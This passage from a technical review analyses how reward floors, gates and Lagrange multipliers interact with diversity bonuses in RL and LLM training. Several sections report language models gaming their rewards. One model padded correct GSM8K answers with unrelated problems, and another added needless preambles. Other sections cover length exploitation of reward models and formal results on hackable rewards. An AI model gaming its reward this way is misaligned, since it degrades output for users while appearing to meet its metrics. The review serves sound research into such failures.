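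| Model | Diversity | Accuracy, standard mode | NoveltyBench quality, diverse mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 → 0.482 | 62.9 → 73.2 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 0.136 → 0.909 | 75.8 → 76.8 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.217 → 0.373 | 46.7 → 51.9 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.234 → 0.528 | 44.9 → 60.7 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

Quality rose in two cases and fell by about a third in the other two, which had the highest diversity scores after training. The gate kept MoDA from collapsing the way the ungated sum did, but it did not reliably preserve quality. The gains in standard accuracy also call for some caution, because about five-sixths of the gain for Qwen3-8B without thinking comes from two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

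The paper also compares its own method with DARLING on Qwen3-8B. Trained on the kind of data that Li and colleagues used, DARLING raised diversity only from 0.132 to 0.185 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.7 per cent. Although the designers of a rival method ran this comparison, it suggests that DARLING's large gains on Llama may not carry over to every model.

### What a gate costs

A gated bonus cannot help an agent find its first success. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a novelty bonus given only after the agent had scored well would be useless, because the agent needs the bonus to score at all. SMERL's way of setting the floor would also fail there, because a reference agent that never scores would set the floor at zero. Every policy would then qualify for the bonus, and the gated reward would become an ordinary weighted sum.

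For language models, the same drawback appears on hard problems, where many groups of responses contain no correct answer. With a strict gate and an outcome reward, the model learns nothing from those groups. This is safer than using GRPO without a gate, which pushes the model at full strength towards unusual wrong answers, but progress then depends on the model finding correct answers by chance. MoDA partly avoids this problem because its quality reward still rises as responses improve below the threshold.

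The reward also jumps at the threshold. In SMERL, if the discriminator always recognises a policy among five, that policy receives a bonus of log 5, or about 1.6, per step. With λ = 10 and an episode of 200 steps, reaching the threshold adds about 3,200 points at once, even if the policy barely reaches it. Under MoDA, a tiny difference between two reward-model scores can determine whether a response receives a bonus of 10, so noise in the reward model affects training far more than it would under a smooth reward. DARLING and GARDO have no such jump because their diversity terms shrink to zero as the quality score or the advantage approaches zero.

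When returns vary between episodes, SMERL's expected bonus rises gradually with a policy's average return instead of jumping at the floor, but policies that average below the floor sometimes collect it too. Suppose the floor is 90 and returns have a standard deviation of 5. A policy that averages 95 passes about 84 per cent of the time, and one that averages 85 passes about 16 per cent of the time. This difference gives the agent a reason to stay well above the floor. But the policy that averages 85 still collects the bonus in roughly one episode in six, which may be enough to make it worthwhile if the bonus is large.

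The gate in SMERL depends on the whole episode, so the same action in the same state can earn the bonus in one episode and not in another. The agent learns an average of the two outcomes. It may therefore overvalue or undervalue an action that makes the policy recognisable but slightly raises the risk of failure, depending on which episodes the program has stored.

Finally, a gated bonus rewards new ways of passing the gate's test, whether or not they do the task. If an answer checker accepts a few wrong answers, an unusual wrong answer that passes earns more than a common correct one. MoDA's reward model tends to score long responses higher, and GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with needless preambles. Removing the preambles raised its NoveltyBench quality by about 20 per cent, to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training.

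MoDA's penalties cover faults that its designers foresaw, and each one reintroduces a weight that has to be tuned. A language penalty of 0.1 was enough for Qwen and Llama, but GLM-4-9B kept answering in the wrong language, so the researchers had to raise the penalty to either 10 or 100 (the paper gives both values).

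## When the multiplier fails to hold the floor

A gate withholds the bonus from any episode that fails its test. A Lagrange multiplier changes the weights only after the task return has dropped, and the change affects only later training. A policy can therefore miss even a well-chosen floor until the multiplier has adjusted enough. The three-policy example can illustrate this with a floor of 6, a step size of 0.1 and a starting μ of 0.5, if the agent finds the best policy for the current μ before each update.

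| μ | Policy chosen | Task return | Diversity return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 0 | 8 |
| 1.1 | A | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | C | 0 | 8 |
| 1.3 | A | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | A | 10 | 0 |

The fifth update brings μ back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. The average task return is exactly 6, and the average diversity return is 3.2, the highest any mixture can achieve under this floor. But a designer who stops at a random moment and keeps the current policy has a two-in-five chance of keeping C, which earns no task reward.

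With the earlier, smaller step size of 0.02, μ stayed between 0.74 and 0.90, but the agent still switched between A and C. A steady multiplier is therefore not evidence that the policy has stopped switching.

### What the average guarantees

The update rule itself limits how far the average can fall below the floor. Write b for the floor and $J_k$ for the task return at update k. Each update raises μ by at least $\eta(b-J_k)$, because the rule that μ cannot go below zero can only push it up. Adding K updates together gives

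$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(b-J_k)\;\le\;\frac{\mu_K-\mu_0}{\eta K}$$

If μ has risen from 0.5 to 1.3 after 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, the average shortfall is at most 0.008, however well the agent learns. This bound does not apply to any single $J_k$, including the last.

A designer can use the average by saving every policy and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. In the example, two episodes in five would still earn nothing.

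Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero, meaning that the lowest upper limit the Lagrangian gives on diversity equals the diversity of the best permitted policy. In the example, both are 3.2. If the agent could choose only A, B or C without mixing them, the best permitted policy would be B, with a diversity of 3, and the gap would be 0.2.

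This theorem is about the value of the best solution, so it does not imply that the policy at a given update is close to that solution. It also assumes fixed rewards, so it does not cover bonuses that depend on the other policies, such as DOMiNO's.

The method also assumes that some policy can earn a task return above the floor. Suppose a behaviour x earns a task return of 1 − x² and a diversity return of x. With a multiplier μ on the task return, the agent maximizes its combined reward at x = 1/(2μ), where it falls short of the best task return by 1/(4μ²). If the floor is 0.9, a multiplier of about 1.6 is enough. If the floor is 1, the shortfall is 0.01 at μ = 5 and 0.0001 at μ = 50. It never reaches zero, so the multiplier keeps rising until the bonus has almost no influence.

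### Why the swings can grow

Most agents change their policies gradually instead of jumping from A to C. Let p be the share of episodes in which the agent plays C. Its task return is then 10(1 − p), which exceeds the floor of 6 by 4 − 10p. If the agent and the multiplier both take small steps along their own slopes, the updates are

$$p\leftarrow p+0.01\,(8-10\mu),\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu-0.01\,(4-10p)$$

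If p and μ start at the correct solution, p = 0.4 and μ = 0.8, these updates leave them there. From any other starting point, p and μ circle the solution, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5 per cent per update. A full circle takes about 63 updates and increases the distance by 37 per cent. The growth stops only when p reaches 0 or 1.

This happens because μ lags behind the policy. μ keeps rising while the policy is below the floor, so the weight on the task reward is highest just as the policy gets back to the floor, and the policy overshoots. With steps a tenth as large, each cycle is only about 3 per cent wider than the last but takes about 628 updates, so the policy spends longer below the floor each time.

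Estimating the task return from a running average of old episodes adds more delay. A sigmoid on the multiplier can also add delay because its ends are flat. If a policy stays well above the floor for a long time, σ drifts towards zero, and the multiplier recovers slowly when the policy drops below the floor.

### Damping the multiplier

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke and colleagues treated the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The ordinary rule adds up past shortfalls, which engineers call integral control. They added a term proportional to the current shortfall and another based on how fast the shortfall is changing.

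The proportional term alone makes the example converge. If the weight on the task reward is μ plus 0.1 times the current shortfall, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 4.6 per cent per update instead of growing. The weight now falls as soon as the policy starts to recover, before μ comes down.

Stooke and colleagues reported better results than the ordinary rule gave in Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots must keep a cost below a limit. Safety Gym has no diversity bonus, so this is only indirect evidence for methods like DOMiNO. The extra terms also pass measurement noise into the reward. If the estimated return has a standard deviation of 5, the proportional term in the example randomly moves the weight by about 0.5, more than half the correct value.

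*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) proves that the last policy converges under its method, whereas ordinary methods guarantee convergence only for the average. The method uses "optimistic" updates, which replace the current slope with twice the current slope minus the previous one. In the example, this turns growth of 0.5 per cent per update into a decline of 0.5 per cent. Such proofs need a well-behaved objective, and a bonus that rewards policies for moving apart usually isn't one.

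Both remedies require an agent that can settle on a mixture of A and C. If the agent always switches entirely to whichever has the higher total, no rule for μ can make it stop at 60/40.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching instead in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The policy receives the current multipliers as part of its input, and the program keeps updating the multipliers after training. In the example, the policy would learn to play C when μ is below 0.8 and A when it is above. A user who ran the policy together with the update rule would see C, A, C, A, A, and the average would meet the floor. The guarantee applies to the average over a long run, so it is better suited to a delivery robot that must average six parcels an hour than to a system that a user queries once.

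Diversity methods usually take a simpler precaution. They bound the multiplier with a sigmoid and use a small step size so that it changes slowly, which gives the policy and the diversity measure time to adjust to each new reward. This doesn't remove the switching between A and C, which still occurred in the run with a step size of 0.02.

### Two methods that learn from recorded data

An unstable multiplier is harder to correct when the agent cannot try out its policies. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained several skills from recorded data alone. Their method, DOI, uses a large dataset of mixed behaviour and a small set of states visited by an expert. It maximises a discriminator reward while requiring each skill to stay close to the expert.

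DOI measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a skill visits the same state-action pairs as the expert equally often and grows as they differ. The divergence may not exceed a limit k (the paper writes ε). The constraint is therefore on imitation and protects task return only indirectly. With n skills, each state-action pair earns

$$(1-\sigma(u))\,\frac{\log\left(n\,q(z\mid s)\right)}{n}+\sigma(u)\,\log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_O(s,a)}$$

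where $d_E$ and $d_O$ are how often the pair occurs in the expert's behaviour and in the mixed dataset. The multiplier u rises when a skill strays beyond the limit.

On Solo12, a four-legged robot, Vlastelica and colleagues plotted σ(u) and the violation for one arbitrarily chosen skill over three runs. With k at 1 or 2, σ fluctuated around a steady level and the violation stayed near zero. With k at 0, the skill constantly violated the limit and σ stayed at 1. This is expected, because that setting leaves no slack and only an exact copy of the expert has a divergence of zero. Three skills of a simulated ant showed similar fluctuations, with violations close to zero.

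These plots are among the few direct measurements of constraint violations in diversity methods, but they show the same estimate of the violation that the program uses to adjust the multiplier. The program computes this estimate from the recorded data. If the estimate is wrong, the multiplier settles at the wrong level and the error doesn't appear in the plot.

The largest losses appear in results where the paper reports no violations. The table gives average returns for two simulated bodies, with 200 expert trajectories mixed into the data. "Random" and "medium replay" describe where the rest of the data came from.

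| Body and data | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 107.4 | 103.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Walker, medium replay | 98.3 | 74.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 68.4 | 50.9 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium replay | 73.6 | 69.9 | 23.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |

The walker loses nearly all its return between k = 0.5 and k = 1. Without figures for the constraint violations, a reader cannot tell whether the multiplier failed or the limit was too loose. A loose limit is quite possible, because a skill that repeats only a fraction f of the expert's behaviour, in the same proportions, has a divergence of log(1/f). As far as the physics permits, a limit of 1 therefore lets a skill repeat any 37 per cent of what the expert does and leave out the rest, and a limit of 4 lets it repeat only 2 per cent. A skill that just stands at the starting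 position might satisfy the limit. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest that a stable walking gait leaves little room for variation, and they propose constraining return instead in future work.

Vlastelica and colleagues fixed σ at 0.5 for their obstacle test, so its good result for diversity is not evidence about the multiplier. The robot had to get past a box higher than any in its training data. An imitation policy usually got stuck in front of the box, while one of the three skills reliably went round the left side. In further tests they found that fixed weights generally worked well, though a fixed weight doesn't let the designer choose a limit on the divergence.

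*Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) attributes some of DOI's instability to its changing reward. DOI's mathematics assumes that the reward stays fixed while the program learns a value function, which estimates future reward from each state. In practice, the multiplier and the discriminator change the reward at every iteration, often after a single learning step. The program uses the value function to weight each recorded action, so errors in it spread to the policy, the diversity score and the estimated violation, which all depend on those weights.

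Dual-Force replaces the discriminator with DOMiNO's Van der Waals reward, which the program can compute from weighted averages of the recorded features. It also gives the policy and the value function a code that describes the current reward. A separate network, trained beforehand on random functions and some simple hand-written ones, compresses the reward function into this code. When the multiplier changes, the policy receives a new code and can treat the new reward as a different task instead of having to unlearn the old one.

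The stored codes also let a user recall the policy from any earlier iteration, which helps if training swings between good and bad policies. Kolev and colleagues acknowledge that some iterations may temporarily give up imitation for diversity. After training, they keep only the skills that earn at least half of the expert's return, measured with a reward that was not used in training.

That filter sensibly protects the user, but it hides how often training missed the constraint. Every skill in the results earns at least half the expert's return because the others were removed. The paper says a "large fraction" imitate the expert and earn high reward, but doesn't give the fraction. It plots the estimated violation but gives no figures for it in the text. It also reports no run without the reward codes, so their contribution to stability is untested.

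The skills themselves look useful. On the walking task, they covered low, middle and high body positions. Several skills did better than the imitation policy when fences blocked one side of the obstacle, but the best skills only matched it when both sides were blocked.

A designer who uses such a filter still has to decide what to do with the policies it rejects. In the three-policy example, training produced only A and C, so keeping the policies that earn at least 6 would leave only A. This would protect the task reward but reduce the diversity return to zero.

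### A floor under diversity

Some methods instead maximise task return while requiring a minimum amount of diversity δ. In the three-policy example with δ = 3, the best single policy is B, which earns a task return of 6. With δ = 5, only C qualifies, and the task return is 0. If the agent may mix A and C, the best task return is 6.25 for δ = 3 and 3.75 for δ = 5. The problem sets no minimum task return, so the return can fall as far as the diversity target requires.

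When the task-reward floor is unreachable, the policy loses diversity. If the floor is set on diversity instead and can't be reached, the multiplier grows until the task reward has little influence on training.

Fu, Du and colleagues, in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, train policies one after another with a method called SIPO. Each new policy must keep a distance of at least δ from every earlier one. They say that SIPO, unlike DOMiNO, "fully accepts sub-optimal strategies".

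Experiments on a simulated humanoid show the loss in task reward. SIPO-RBF rewards a policy for visiting states far from those that earlier policies visited. SIPO-WD trains a network to score how well a state separates the new policy from an earlier one. The table lists average returns over five runs.

| Policy, in order of training | SIPO-RBF | SIPO-WD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,864 | 3,909 |
| 2 | 3,747 | 3,784 |
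| 3 | 3,092 | 3,770 |
| 4 | 2,333 | 3,590 |

PPO, trained on the task reward alone, earned 5,299, and the fourth SIPO-RBF policy earned less than half of that. The first policy has no diversity constraint in either version of SIPO, yet its average reward differs by almost 1,000 between them, so random variation is large. The decline under SIPO-RBF is too large to dismiss as random variation, but the one under SIPO-WD may be noise. SIPO-WD also produced the more varied set, with an average distance between joint torques of 0.71, against 0.53 for SIPO-RBF, so how much task reward is lost to diversity depends on how the bonus measures it.

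Task reward need not fall if the task has enough good solutions. On two maps of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, all four SIPO-RBF policies won about 97 per cent or more of their games. But in a simulated football corner kick, the win rate of successive SIPO-WD policies fell from 78 per cent to 57, 56 and 31.

SIPO caps its multipliers at 10, which makes convergence easier to prove but weakens the constraint. With a cap of Λ, a policy can score higher by missing the diversity target if it gains more than Λ in task return for each unit of missing diversity. At the optimum, the shortfall is therefore at most the task return gained by missing the target, divided by Λ. Fu and colleagues prove that SIPO converges near a point that small changes cannot improve much, and that the error in the constraint shrinks as Λ grows. Such a point may still be far from the best solution.

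The SIPO experiments support adjusting the multiplier rather than fixing it. In a football exercise with three attackers and one defender, SIPO-WD found three distinct strategies in a set of four policies. With the multiplier fixed at 0.2, it found one, and training did not converge in two exercises with full teams. The only fixed value tested was 0.2, so another might work better.

SIPO remained sensitive to the scale of the diversity reward even with adjustment of the multiplier. Fu and colleagues had to match the largest possible diversity reward to the largest task return. When the diversity reward was too large, the new policy oscillated around the required distance, and when it was too small, the policies were not diverse. They also had to calibrate the required distance, δ. They trained two policies without a constraint, measured the distance between them, and set δ to 1.2 or 1.4 times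 that distance. The reported scores for the finished policies use other measures, such as joint torques and ball-passing routes, so they don't show whether each policy met δ.

Training all the policies together creates more multipliers that can interfere with one another. Ten policies have 45 pairs, each with its own constraint, but when policies are trained one at a time, the tenth has only nine constraints. In a simple task with five landmarks, joint training reached an average of 2.2 landmarks and sequential training 4.5. Fu and colleagues also prove that sequential training with half the required distance can match or beat the total task return of the best joint solution at the full distance. The proof only compares diverse sets with each other, so a large δ can still lower the task return.

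*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combines a diversity floor with a task-reward target and replaces both multipliers with switches. The table shows what the agent receives.

| | Task return below target | Task return at or above target |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity below δ | Diversity reward only | Diversity reward, counted twice |
| Diversity at or above δ | Task reward only | Both rewards |

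The task reward disappears whenever diversity is below δ, however badly the agent is doing. An agent that cannot reach δ would never learn the task. DGPO's diversity reward is also always negative, starting at log 0.5 (about −0.69) per step and rising towards zero as the policies become recognisable. In a game that ends on defeat, an agent that receives only this reward could therefore increase its total reward by losing quickly.

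The DGPO team tried three values of δ and described the choice as "relatively difficult". The task target was easier to choose. They set it at 90 per cent of the value of an agent trained on the task alone, or 110 per cent if that value was negative. The policies first became distinct, then learned the task, and then became more diverse at a roughly constant task return. The switches worked in that order because the policies could reach the chosen δ.

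### Floors that keep policies from spreading out

The case for putting diversity first is that a task-reward floor can keep a policy from reaching other good solutions. Suppose a policy can move gradually from one good route, x = 0, to another, x = 1, and its task return along the way is 10 − 32x(1 − x). Both routes earn 10, but halfway between them the return is only 2. With a floor of 9, a policy that starts at the first route can move only to about x = 0.03 before it breaks the constraint. The second route also satisfies the floor, but a policy that moves in small steps would have to break the floor for most of the way to reach it.

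A slow multiplier might let the policy fall below the floor by accident, since the floor has little effect until the multiplier has risen. This lag makes a saved policy unreliable, but it can help exploration earlier in training. If a designer removes all the lag from the first update onward, the result may be ten policies that meet the floor and take the same route.

Several experiments have produced this kind of collapse. In 2025 tests by Braun and colleagues, DOMiNO found only a few of the routes through a maze of cylinders, which they blamed on a lack of exploration. Fu and colleagues rebuilt DOMiNO and ran it on the humanoid. Despite their efforts to tune it, its diversity score was 0.01, about the same as SMERL's. SMERL's average return was 4,253, roughly a fifth below PPO's, so it lost task reward and gained almost no variety by this measure. Both comparisons come from designers of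 competing methods, and the humanoid score is based on joint torques, which DOMiNO was not trained to vary, but the two results are consistent.

The DGPO experiments support this. In a task where one agent could go to any of four landmarks, SMERL found only one of the four best solutions. It adds the diversity bonus after the agent has learned to do well, so its policies varied their route to the landmark they had already found. Adding the task and diversity rewards together found two solutions, and DGPO found all four. In a harder version with three agents and two best solutions, the agents found only one when Chen, Huang and colleagues removed DGPO's early stage that requires diversity and kept the task-reward target.

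## When the floor holds and the task still suffers

A task-reward floor protects only what the task reward measures. If the reward checks only the final answer, the policy can stay above the floor while the rest of its output gets worse. This failure comes from how the reward is specified, even though the weights and multipliers work correctly.

The clearest example is DQO, the determinant-based method for language models mentioned at the start. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues designed it to reward differences in meaning rather than wording (*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, 2025).

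### Diversity as a volume

DQO samples k responses to a prompt and passes each one through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector of length 1. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program then fills a k × k matrix L with the dot products of the vectors and takes its determinant, which is the squared volume of the solid that the vectors span. For two responses with a similarity of c, this is

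$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

Duplicates score 0, responses with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75, and unrelated responses score 1.

Average distance can be high even when the responses form two tight, distant clusters, and the determinant guards against this. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues asked each trained model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. The model trained on the task reward alone named Tokyo 97 times. The model trained with a bonus for average distance named four cities, and New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of its answers. The model trained with the determinant as its bonus named eleven cities.

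The objective is a weighted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i)+\lambda\log\det L\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The last term penalises moving away from a reference model, and the paper writes α for λ. Because the logarithm falls without limit as responses become duplicates, the program adds the identity matrix I to L. Each response then earns the difference that its presence makes:

$$D_i=\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

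where $L_{-i}$ leaves out response i. With four responses, the smallest possible value is log 1.25, or about 0.22, when all four are identical. The largest is log 2, or about 0.69, when a response is unrelated to the other three.

With λ = 1 and an outcome reward of 1, a correct response earns at least 1.22 in total and a wrong one at most 0.69, so even an unusual wrong response can't outscore a correct one.

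### A correct answer followed by another problem

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with an outcome reward and the diversity bonus. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text.

In the paper's example, Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins. The model correctly answers that she has 110 coins in total. It then adds an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and starts to solve it. The extra text moves the response's vector away from those of the other responses, so its diversity score rises while its task reward stays at 1.

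The team tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that text on another subject would earn less. The model then added text that was only superficially related to the prompt. For example, after working out that Bobby's lunches and breaks take five hours a week, it made up a second problem about how long Bobby walks his dog.

No positive λ prevents this, because if the extra text raises diversity from D to D′, the padded response earns 1 + λD′ and the plain one earns only 1 + λD. DQO has no floor, but a floor on accuracy would not have helped, since the padded answers are correct. They would also pass a gate that tests each answer. A designer who tracked only accuracy and diversity would see good results on both.

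The paper gives one sample response for each version of the reward and doesn't report how often this happened. It also doesn't report how often the model ran on into new problems before training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, and such models often continue past the end of an answer, so the bonus may have strengthened an existing behavior rather than created a new one.

### Whether outcome rewards are inherently open to this

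Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues believe that outcome rewards alone are inherently susceptible to reward hacking, especially when combined with other objectives. They are right that an outcome reward depends only on the answer. Whether a model gains by exploiting this depends on two other parts of the design.

The response about Bobby ends with a second answer, 14, after the same marker that introduced the first, so a checker that read the last marked answer would have scored it as wrong. The program could also have measured diversity only on the text before the first answer. The paper tests neither change, and a model might then put the padding before the answer. That would be harder, because a digression in the middle of a solution can spoil the solution.

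The other factor is the diversity measure. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which all used the same outcome reward, accuracy rose when a trained classifier measured diversity. It fell when the measure was a count of word sequences that responses didn't share, which the model exploited by adding digressions. In DIVER, responses grew much longer only when wrong answers could earn the bonus, although limiting the bonus to correct answers doesn't rule out padding.

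"Inherently" is therefore too strong if it means that hacking will follow. An outcome reward leaves hacking possible, and a bonus that counts irrelevant text rewards the model for it.

### Three premises

A policy can satisfy the floor exactly and still do worse work if three conditions hold: the floor constrains only what the task reward measures, the bonus pushes behaviour to vary in ways the task reward does not measure, and some of what goes unmeasured matters to the designer.

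The first premise is true by definition, but an omission can be harmless. In one version of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each, but the reward counts only the attic and bedroom. This reward never contradicts the true one. A floor of 2 forces the robot to clean both counted rooms, so the result is worth at least 2 whether or not it cleans the kitchen.

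Now suppose the robot can also flood the kitchen, which reduces the value of its work to the owner by 5. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom and floods the kitchen still receives a task reward of 2, but its work is worth −3 to the owner. Training on the task reward alone gives the robot no reason to flood the kitchen, but a diversity bonus does if the other policies leave the kitchen dry.

The second premise depends on the diversity measure. Suppose a policy has two habits, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The task return is 1 − x², the diversity return is x + y, and the designer's true value is 1 − x² − y². With a floor of 0.9 on the task return, the most diverse policy has x ≈ 0.32 and y = 1. Raising the floor to 0.99 reduces x to 0.1 but leaves y at 1. The true value is about zero in both cases, although a policy with neither habit would have a true value of 1. A larger multiplier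 wouldn't lower y either, because y doesn't affect the task return. If the diversity measure ignored y, the bonus would not encourage it.

The third premise again involves Skalse and colleagues' hackable rewards, which rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Such pairs can remain even after a floor removes all the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that their theorem about all stationary policies also holds for policies whose return is within a fixed distance ε of the best, which is the set that a floor permits.

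This result applies to a frozen diversity bonus and the designer's true goal. Unless the two agree completely above the floor, or one is constant there, some pair of permitted policies exists in which the worse one earns the higher bonus. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward, but the result suggests that a constraint on an incomplete reward doesn't remove the problem.

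The theorem does not show that training will find such a pair or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who deliberately built flawed rewards and saw hacking in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a more lenient definition, which compares the trained policy with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition covers only measured rewards that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Whether the padded GSM8K answers count as hacking depends on the reference. They may be an improvement on the untrained model's answers, because more of them are correct, but they are worse for readers than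 the answers of a model that solves just as many problems and then stops.

### Failures that an average allows

A floor on the average task reward can permit serious failures, even if the reward measures everything. In the 60/40 solution to the three-policy example, the agent met its floor exactly but earned nothing in two out of five episodes. With an outcome reward, a floor of 0.9 allows a model to fail one time in ten.

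If the average runs over all prompts, a model can meet a floor of 0.9 while getting every question wrong in a category that makes up a tenth of them. A designer who chose 0.9 because she was willing to accept slightly weaker answers might not accept complete failure in one category.

Pan and colleagues describe the ideal policy as one that puts nearly all its probability on acceptable responses and spreads it evenly among them. The exponential solution to their entropy objective, however, gives every response some probability. If good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones have a reward of 0, and the floor of 0.9 just binds, exactly 10 per cent of the probability goes to bad responses, which is the most the floor allows. Bad responses are all equally likely, so a particular near miss is no more likely than a particular string of nonsense.

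### What the slack buys

The agent can also use the permitted loss in ways the designer never intended. Suppose a delivery robot can earn at most 100 points and its floor is 90. The designer expects some routes to be ten seconds slower, losing 1 point per second. The task reward also deducts 4 points for knocking over a chair. If each second of delay adds 0.1 to the diversity return and each fallen chair adds 2, a ten-second delay loses 10 points and adds only 1 to the diversity return. Knocking over two chairs and arriving two seconds late also loses 10 points, but adds 4.2.

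The task reward did include a penalty for knocking over chairs, but the penalty was too small. Under ordinary training this mistake would probably go unnoticed, because the best policy arrives on time and knocks nothing over. It matters once the policy is allowed to lose some points, because the bonus steers the policy toward whichever loss adds the most diversity per point. A penalty of 50 points per chair would have prevented the problem, since knocking over even one chair would have exceeded the allowance.

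Designers who set a floor below 100 per cent therefore need more accurate penalties than designers who want only the best policy, because a reward can rank the best policy first and still penalise worse policies by the wrong amounts.

### Scoring the whole response

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues report that the padding did not occur when they replaced the outcome reward with a reward model that scores the whole response. With this reward, DQO solved 76.3 per cent of GSM8K problems on a single try, compared with 76.8 per cent for GRPO alone. With ten tries, DQO solved 91.2 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for GRPO alone.

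Quality fell when the bonus was stronger, despite the reward model. The team varied γ, the weight on the identity matrix, which limits how heavily the determinant penalises near-duplicates. In the table, quality is a reward-model score for Dolly, a set of general instructions, and the percentage of problems solved on a single try for GSM8K.

| Task | γ | Share of distinct four-word sequences | Quality |
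|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| Dolly, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| Dolly, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 |
| GSM8K, λ = 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 76.7 |
| GSM8K, λ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K, λ = 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 63.5 |

With four responses, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 widens the gap between the smallest and largest bonus from 0.47 to 2.12. This has much the same effect as multiplying λ by 4.5, so the collapse looks like an ordinary case of the bonus outweighing the task reward. A floor on the reward-model score could have prevented the collapse. The padding, however, would have occurred even with a floor on accuracy.

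Scorers of whole responses can also be exploited. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses 30 per cent longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards.

In the same paper, an outcome check would have caught a failure that reward models missed. Three policies, each trained on several tasks at once with a different reward model, all scored zero on GSM8K. The instructions required the answer after four hash signs, but the policies put it in a box, as another dataset required. *RLAR* treats this as reward hacking, although the policies may simply have generalised one format because nothing penalised it.

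None of those experiments in *RLAR* used a diversity bonus. A bonus could make such blind spots worse if it rewarded a fault that the scorer misses. Foreign-language text is a plausible example. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that trained on their own verification of their stories, without a diversity bonus, and inserted non-English tokens into the stories. Such tokens would raise the score on most measures of diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* had to add a separate penalty for language mixing, despite MoDA's quality threshold.

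The threshold also failed to fully protect quality on HypoBench, which asks a model to propose hypotheses from data. Quality in the diverse mode fell by 2 to 6 per cent in three of four comparisons. Those losses are small compared with the gain in diversity, which rose from 0.144 to 0.547 for Qwen3-8B. Scoring the whole response is still a clear improvement on checking only the answer, but it relies on a learned scorer, whose faults are harder to list in advance.

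Penalties for known faults help, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. DQO's similarity term is a small example, since it rewarded the story about Bobby's dog.

### Separate floors for a walking robot

When the reward gives the wrong weight to the losses that the floor allows, a more direct remedy is to set a separate floor for each kind of loss. Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023) extended DOMiNO in this way in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*. They used their method, DOMiNiC, to train the four-legged robot Solo12 to reach a target among boxes within six seconds.

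They divided the rewards into three groups:

| Group | What it rewards | Optimality ratio in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reaching the target position and orientation | 0.9 |
| Regulariser | Smooth actions, low torques, a level body, no contact except by the feet, no stalling | 0.8 |
| Style | Facing the target, moving towards it, keeping the joints near their usual angles | 0.7 |

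Every skill has to meet all three floors:

$$\max\;\text{Diversity}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_j(\pi)\ge\alpha_j J_j^*\ \text{ for every group } j$$

The estimates of $J_j^*$ come from an expert policy trained without the diversity reward. With a single floor of 0.85 on the average of the three groups, a skill could score 1 on both task and style but only 0.55 on the regulariser. The separate floor of 0.8 on the regulariser prevents this.

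Each skill has one multiplier $u_j$ per group, and the training signal for an action is

$$\left(1-\max_j\sigma(u_j)\right)a_D+\sum_j\sigma(u_j)\,a_j$$

where $a_D$ and $a_j$ estimate how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour, for diversity and for group j. If the three sigmoids are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, diversity has a weight of only 0.1. One violated floor is therefore enough to suppress the bonus, however well the skill does on the other two. All the skills also train without the bonus for the first 800 of 2,000 iterations, so they start near the expert's level.

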